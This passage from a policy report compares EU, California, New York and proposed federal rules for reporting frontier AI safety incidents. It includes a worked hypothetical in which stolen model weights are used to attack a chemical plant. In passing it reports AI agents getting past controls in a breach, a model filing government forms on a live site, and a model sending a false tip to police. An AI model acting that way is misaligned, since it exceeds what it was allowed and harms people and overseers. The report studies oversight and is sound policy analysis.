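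The most useful sentence in the note names the fact that would change the decision. For example, "No known injury; reopen if anyone is hurt" shows the next duty officer what to look for. "Does not meet the threshold" gives no such guidance, and a company that pastes that phrase into every file will struggle to show that anyone considered the case.

Nobody outside the company normally sees these notes, so a filer who is too lenient could go unnoticed for years. Johnson reports that the federal guidance encourages companies to let independent auditors assess their controls and monitoring of agent tests. An auditor could also read a sample of the decisions not to report. Critics have asked why Anthropic and OpenAI rely on small nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research when established incident response firms exist. Such a firm might suit this job, which requires investigative experience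 more than knowledge of AI.

### What published procedures leave open

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so some description of their incident response is public. Anthropic says that its version, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents. Anthropic (2023) also maintains a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with a companion policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation. Employees can use the companion policy to report that the company has broken its own rules. But an AI agent can misbehave without any breach of company policy, and staff should know that such cases go to the duty officer.

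Three new versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in the ten weeks from 29 April to 8 July 2026. If a company revises its compliance framework this often, the incident record should note which version was in force. Otherwise the company could consult the wrong version and make a false statement about whether it had followed its framework.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal is to respond to incidents in a rapid, coordinated way", and added that it was still improving its protocols for AI safety incidents (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). That goal doesn't specify a response time, and the Hugging Face breach eight months later suggests that coordination needed improvement. OpenAI's policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*,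 acknowledge that the agents involved in the breach got past existing controls, and call for the industry to apply the lessons to monitoring and incident response.

The frameworks that the institute's comparison uses for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from July to September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they are a poor guide to how these companies report incidents now. The institute compared them with the Code's rule on "go/no-go decisions", which concern whether to develop, release or use a model. A company can schedule a launch decision and give a committee weeks to consider it. It doesn't have that time during an incident, so a good launch procedure is weak evidence of a good incident procedure.

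A company's internal procedure may be more specific than its public document. Companies have good reasons not to publish the names of their duty staff or tell intruders how long they keep logs. But they could safely publish their internal time limits and whether one person can file a report alone, so that outsiders could judge whether a company can meet New York's deadline.

METR's example framework, which draws on the Code and SB 53, includes sections on readiness for serious incidents and on record keeping. METR last updated it in November 2025, four months before New York's reporting rule became final, so a developer that adopts it must add New York's reasonable-belief trigger. An earlier version commits the developer to reporting timelines "based on incident severity". That suits the Code, but California and New York each have a single ordinary deadline for all critical safety incidents.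 METR says it does not believe the framework is state of the art.

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is more practical. Its ten practices run from preparation to reporting. It treats affected parties, government and the public as separate audiences, which is sensible because telling Hugging Face about a breach does not satisfy a duty to tell the AI Office. But it mainly concerns training and evaluation, and says only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy agents, such as the one that built the Lyon hospital's agent.

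The federal agencies have not settled who should do what when several companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Until then, companies will have to decide in their contracts who saves the hospital's logs and who calls whom.

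### Stolen weights and a later injury

Suppose an intruder copies a model's complete weights on Sunday 28 February 2027. The developer is in San Francisco and has signed the Code. It sells the model in the EU, used more than 10^26 operations to train it and did part of the work in New York. All times are local to San Francisco.

At 09:00 on Monday 1 March, day one, the duty officer receives an alert about an unusual file transfer and saves the storage and network logs. At 11:00, engineers confirm that somebody used a contractor's password to copy the weights. The duty officer finds no sign that anyone is in immediate danger and records that finding.

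The two severity forms give different results. Under the Code, the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the initial report is due by the end of Saturday 6 March. Under the state laws, a theft with no known injury meets none of the four tests. By Monday evening the filer has decided to report only to the AI Office. The note for California and New York reads: "Unauthorized copying of weights confirmed. No known injury. Reopen if anyone is hurt through use of the copy."

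A company that had based its intake process on the federal definition of a control incident might not have opened a case, because a person stole the weights and no agent disobeyed its instructions.

On Tuesday, the developer warns other members of the Frontier Model Forum about the intruder's method. The members' agreement covers threats involving unauthorized access to frontier models, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Forum distinguishes this kind of information sharing from incident reporting, which is formal notification to a designated authority. The warning therefore does not replace the EU report, but a copy goes into the incident record because it describes the same events.

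The filer sends the EU report on Wednesday 3 March, labeled as an initial report:

| Required part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | An intruder copied the weights on 28 February 2027. We learned of this on 1 March. |
| Harm and people affected | We know of no injury. We do not know who has the copy. |
| Chain of events | The intruder used a contractor's password to enter our storage system. We do not yet know how the intruder obtained it. |
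| Model | The current commercial version of our main model. |
| Evidence of involvement | Storage and network logs, which we have saved. |
| Response | We have closed the account, replaced all related passwords and hired outside investigators. |
| Recommended action | We ask the AI Office to tell us of any sign that someone is using the copy. |

The report omits any speculation about the intruder's identity and any claim that the theft poses no danger. The first update is due by Wednesday 31 March.

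At 10:00 on Saturday 6 March, day six, a security researcher writes to the developer's public reporting address. Somebody attacked a chemical plant in Antwerp on Friday, and a worker is in the hospital with burns. The researcher has found the attacker's server. It holds a copy of the model and logs of the model opening a valve at the plant. The researcher attaches digital fingerprints of the files, and by 13:00 engineers have confirmed that they match the stolen weights. The server is still running and has access to two more plants.

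The duty officer first repeats the danger check and calls the Belgian police and both plants. The filer then reconsiders Monday's decision. The theft now appears to have resulted in bodily injury, so the incident probably meets the state weights test. A developer would be unwise to miss a deadline by relying on the legal argument that the attack, rather than the theft, caused the burns.

The cautious choice is to count from 10:00, because the researcher's message already contained strong evidence:

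| Report | Due | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent-risk report, both states | Sunday 7 March, 10:00 | Saturday 6 March, to the Belgian police |
| New York report | Tuesday 9 March, 10:00 | Monday 8 March |
| EU report on the worker's injury | End of Sunday 21 March | Monday 8 March, as an update |
| California report | Sunday 21 March, or Monday 22 March under the state's weekend rule | Monday 8 March |

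California would allow two more weeks, but the facts are ready and the filer gains little by waiting. Both states receive this statement:

> On 28 February 2027 an intruder copied the weights of our main commercial model. On 6 March we learned that someone had used a copy in an attack on a chemical plant in Antwerp on 5 March. One worker was injured. The incident may meet the weights test because the theft appears to have resulted in bodily injury. It did not involve our internal use of the model.

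The state forms ask for the date of the incident, which could be the date of the theft or of the injury. Giving both dates in each report avoids having to choose, and officials who compare the reports will find the same dates.

In Wednesday's report to the AI Office, the developer said it knew of no injury, but Monday's reports describe one. The reports don't conflict because the developer learned of the injury on 6 March at 10:00, as the EU update explains. An official in California might still ask why the state heard nothing for a week after the theft. The developer can answer with the note from 1 March, which gives the legal reason and identifies the fact that later changed the decision.

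The weak point in this case is the researcher's message, which arrived on a Saturday. If it had gone to a customer support inbox, an employee might have read it that morning and left it for the legal team to find on Monday. New York's 72-hour deadline would probably still have run from Saturday, leaving about a day to file. The developer would not have warned the people near the other two plants all weekend.

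## How governments could align their reporting rules

In the stolen-weights example, the developer reported the same events to the AI Office, Cal OES and the New York office, under different tests and deadlines. Governments could reduce this duplication in four ways, each removing a different part of the work.

| Kind of alignment | What would change | What the developer would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
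| Common form | Every authority asks for the same facts in the same layout. | Apply each legal test, meet each deadline and send each report |
| Common recipient | One office or portal receives reports and passes them on. | Apply each legal test and meet each deadline |
| Recognition | A report that satisfies one law also satisfies another. | Meet the standards of the law it reports under |
| Identical legal tests | The same events are reportable everywhere. | Send each report by its own deadline |

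Aligning one part of the reporting rules does not align the rest. California and New York already have identical tests for which incidents must be reported, yet a developer must report to both. Recognition, where one government accepts compliance with another's rules, would save the most work, and both states' laws already allow it for federal standards.

### Federal standards in place of state rules

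Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting rules, according to the text at Counsel Stack. The federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require a report to California.

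A developer can then declare to Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard. To the extent that it does, it counts as complying with California's reporting section. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

New York copied this mechanism, but the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* also requires a developer that follows a designated federal standard to send the New York office a copy of each incident report when it reports to federal authorities. Recognition in New York would therefore remove the separate deadline and test, but developers would still have to report to the state. In California, recognition could end reporting to the state as well, and Cal OES might learn of an incident only if another government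 passed the report on.

A 15-day federal deadline could satisfy California but is unlikely to satisfy New York, which would probably insist on a deadline close to its own 72 hours. Large developers would still have to submit their regular summaries of internal-use risk in both states, because recognition of a federal rule covers only incident reports.

Developers might hesitate to use these clauses if the federal standard covered more incidents than state law. For example, the standard might require a report of every theft of model weights, including thefts that injure nobody. A developer that had declared its intent to follow the standard and then missed the federal deadline for reporting an injury-free theft would violate state law, even though the state's own tests would not have required a report. A developer's declaration can also make voluntary federal guidance binding on it.

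Neither state is known to have designated a standard, and they have little to designate. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI incidents. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is voluntary, and its definition of a control incident excludes theft by a human intruder, so it is not equivalent to the state tests.

### Why a report to the AI Office does not count

Both clauses refer only to *federal* documents, which excludes EU law. A developer could send the AI Office a full account of a death on the first day and still owe a report to each state. The AI Act also does not accept American reports in place of the ones it requires.

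California could extend its clause to the EU more easily than New York could. The Code's deadlines are all 15 days or shorter, so for an incident that meets both the EU and the state tests, Cal OES would seldom wait longer than it does now. New York would usually have to accept a later report, because only the Code's two-day deadline is shorter than 72 hours. Neither state could rely on EU reports alone, because the EU test does not cover harmless deception or minor injuries.

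### The White House's reporting process

The federal government began building its own reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa forms on a live government site. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force then met to adopt its charter and asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

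The task force's accord with the developers is nonbinding, although the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. A state could in theory designate a federal guidance document from this process, but it would first need a written standard with a deadline and a definition to compare with its own.

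The task force has also discussed having critical sectors report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Victims' reports would let officials check a developer's account and could reveal incidents the developer had missed.

To encourage reporting, the task force has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The source, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is a software vendor's news page, so the details are uncertain. A federal agency could not promise leniency on behalf of California's Attorney General.

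A single federal recipient would also have to be independent enough for companies and the public to trust it. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. A developer in a dispute with the White House might then send less candid reports, and the public might doubt that officials would act on a report from a company the White House favored.

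### Congress and the attempt to override state law

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate defeated one attempt in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That December, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted (overridden) state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its provisions ranged from AI literacy to cybersecurity, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal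 framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York uses the same trigger but also has an alternative one, a formal determination that an incident has occurred. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

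The bill's four tests resemble the states' tests but drop most of the requirements for harm. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face breach. The developer in the stolen-weights example would have had to report the theft by 11:00 on Thursday 4 March, two days before anyone knew of the injured worker.

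The fines could also be larger than the states'. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost about $10 million. Unlike the state fines, these would apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

In exchange, states could not "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not "new", though the sponsors' summary and the word "enforce" both count against that reading.

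State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue over violations. Cal OES and the New York office would have no such right, and New York could probably no longer demand its simultaneous copy.

A more serious flaw is that the bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to open a reporting channel but does not delay preemption until the channel exists. If it passed as drafted, developers could spend up to six months with no enforceable state duty and no federal channel to report through. The bill also expressly exempts outside assessors' reports from federal freedom-of-information requests, but not incident reports. Other exemptions might protect trade secrets, but California and New York give developers a clearer assurance.

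The FRONTIER Act has not advanced far. It was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925 and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

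A narrower bill might have better prospects. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, deals only with reporting. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, Representative Moran believes that separating reporting from the wider argument over AI could win more bipartisan support.

Congress could enact the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules without preempting state law, and developers could still file a single report. Cal OES and the New York office could designate the federal rules under the clauses they already have. Developers would then follow one test and one deadline, and New York would still receive its copy.

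### What the states could change themselves

The New York office can make some changes without waiting for the state legislature or the federal government. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law) lets it write rules, which could, for instance, define "loss of control" or require the updates that the EU already receives.

New York's office could also accept the EU's form. An initial report under the Code already contains the date and a description of the incident. It lacks only the reasons the incident qualifies under state law and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could add those two items on a cover page and send New York the same account it sent the AI Office. Cal OES could design its channel to accept this too. The developer would still have to meet each state's statutory deadline, which neither office can change.

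States could also share the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange reports securely with other states. This would suit New York, whose AI office is part of a financial regulator, but California's narrower sharing rules could prevent Cal OES from sending its own reports in return.

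California may instead move further from New York. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) on 7 December 2026, according to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would replace the 15-day deadline with 24 hours, and developers would have one hour to tell an authority if lives were at imminent risk. The summary says the bill would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026, which is roughly what OpenAI asked for in August. The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas New York uses revenue.

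| | California now | New York from January 2027 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | ASSURE Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Is a loss of control reportable if nobody is hurt? | No | No | Yes | Yes, at least for incidents like those of summer 2026 |

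The ASSURE Act would close the most obvious gap in SB 53, but it could also prevent California from recognizing a federal standard. To be recognized, a federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's. A 72-hour federal deadline is much stricter than 15 days but much looser than 24 hours. If California had already designated a standard with that deadline when the ASSURE Act took effect, Cal OES would probably have to revoke the designation.

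A shorter deadline also doesn't speed up detection. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. Even a one-hour deadline would have left most of that delay in place, because Anthropic could not have reported the tip before finding it.

### A common form and a common portal

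The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a form that governments could share. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 items of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory. Countries can adopt these items while keeping their own laws on who must report and when. The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on high-risk AI systems to fit this framework.

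The OECD wrote the framework for all kinds of AI incidents, so frontier developers would probably need extra fields. The most useful fields would cover what today's forms handle worst, such as when the developer learned each important fact and whether the report corrects an earlier one.

A common form also needs shared terms for describing incidents. Hoefer argues that policymakers need a shared way to describe what went wrong before they can decide what to do about it. The October federal guidance is a start, since it separates incidents in which an AI agent crosses a boundary without being told to from those in which an attacker directs it. If the AI Office and the states recorded the same distinction, they could compare reports even though their legal tests differ.

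The EU's proposed single entry point would let companies file incident reports through one portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The portal would pass the reports to the authorities responsible under laws such as the GDPR and NIS2, though each law would keep its own test for which incidents must be reported. The Commission proposed the portal in November 2025, in the same package as the longer GDPR deadline, and it is not yet law.

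The Commission's proposal did not include the AI Act's incident reports among those the portal would accept. After the death in Lyon, the hospital could use the portal to report a data breach and a network disruption, but the model's developer would report separately to the AI Office. Adding Article 55 reports to the portal would be a modest change and would help officials connect the hospital's reports with the developer's. Including American authorities would be much harder, because governments would have to agree on who may read confidential reports and what they may do with them.

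### Lessons from cyber incident reporting

The United States has already tried to align overlapping rules for reporting cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 required CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write a rule making operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had occurred. The act also created a council of federal agencies to reduce duplication.

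The Department of Homeland Security published the council's findings in *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023). The report identified 45 federal reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and recommended a model definition, deadline and form. But the recommendations did not bind the agencies. Two months before the report, the Securities and Exchange Commission had adopted another deadline, four business days for listed companies.

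The 2022 act also has a recognition clause. An operator need not report to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. These agreements take work to set up, and the exception has little effect until CISA's rule is in force. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing that rule.

The state AI clauses are simpler, since each state needs only one regulation and no agreement with the federal government. They also come at an easier time, because only three states have frontier reporting laws and their definitions are similar. An AI council that waited until there were 45 requirements would have to deal with agencies that already had their own forms and staff, and reasons to keep them.

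Sharing arrangements can also lapse. Constantin reported in November 2026 that the US law underpinning cyber information-sharing was due to expire the following month. Developers will be slower to rely on a shared channel if Congress must keep renewing its legal protections.

### One national standard or several duties

Supporters of a national standard usually begin with the burden on companies. Jay Obernolte's office published a statement praising uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares state AI laws to the tolls on the Rhine in medieval Germany, which could be small individually but together slowed shipping.

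The burden of filing separate incident reports is still small, since California and New York ask for four short items and use the same tests. It would grow if other states adopted their own rules. CSIS describes a Massachusetts bill with a 15-day deadline and a Michigan bill that would let developers decide whether and how to report. If all fifty states required a report and each took an hour, one employee would need more than a working week to write them, probably during an emergency.

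A better argument for a national standard is that it could be stronger. The FRONTIER Act's tests would cover thefts of model weights and losses of control that cause no harm, which neither California nor New York now covers. A federal office could also combine a report with intelligence about the attacker and compare incidents from across the country. Few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them, and fifty state offices would have to compete to hire those who do.

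The case for separate state duties rests partly on uncertainty about which rules will work. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues argue that a government that regulates too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later federal policy. Their report is not wholly detached from the law, since one of its writers now works at Cal OES, but the past year supports their argument. California's experience with the Hugging Face breach showed that reporting tests that require harm can miss a serious warning, and the FRONTIER Act was drafted with wider tests.

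CSIS likewise calls the states test beds. It finds that their most demanding proposals failed while modest ones became law, and argues that Congress should learn from the states' experience. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. AEI's argument is about what kind of rule to write, but it also counts against fixing one national definition of an incident too early. If Congress gets the definition wrong and has barred the states from trying another, only Congress can correct it.

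Separate recipients also protect against one office's mistake. Cal OES thought the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold, but the European Commission already knew about it, and California's Attorney General later sued. With a single recipient, one official's narrow reading of the threshold could have ended the matter. This is a strong reason to send reports to several governments, but a much weaker reason to make developers write a different report for each.

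A common form with separate duties would keep that protection and remove much of the clerical work. CSIS found that the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups helped shape the rules on both sides of the Atlantic, so agreement on a list of facts should be achievable. The form would also make contradictions easier to avoid and to spot. However, developers would still have to do the hardest work, which is deciding within hours whether an incident meets each legal test.

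The best arrangement would therefore combine the common form with state acceptance of reports filed under federal rules at least as strict as the state's own. Every state would receive a copy automatically, as New York's law already requires. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a federal law should override state rules only if it meets minimum standards, and then only narrowly. On incident reporting, the FRONTIER Act could come close to that with two changes. Its preemption clause should take effect only once the federal channel is open, and the Under Secretary should have to forward each report to the state offices as well as to attorneys general who ask for it. The AI Office would still need its own report, but the developer could write it from the same form.
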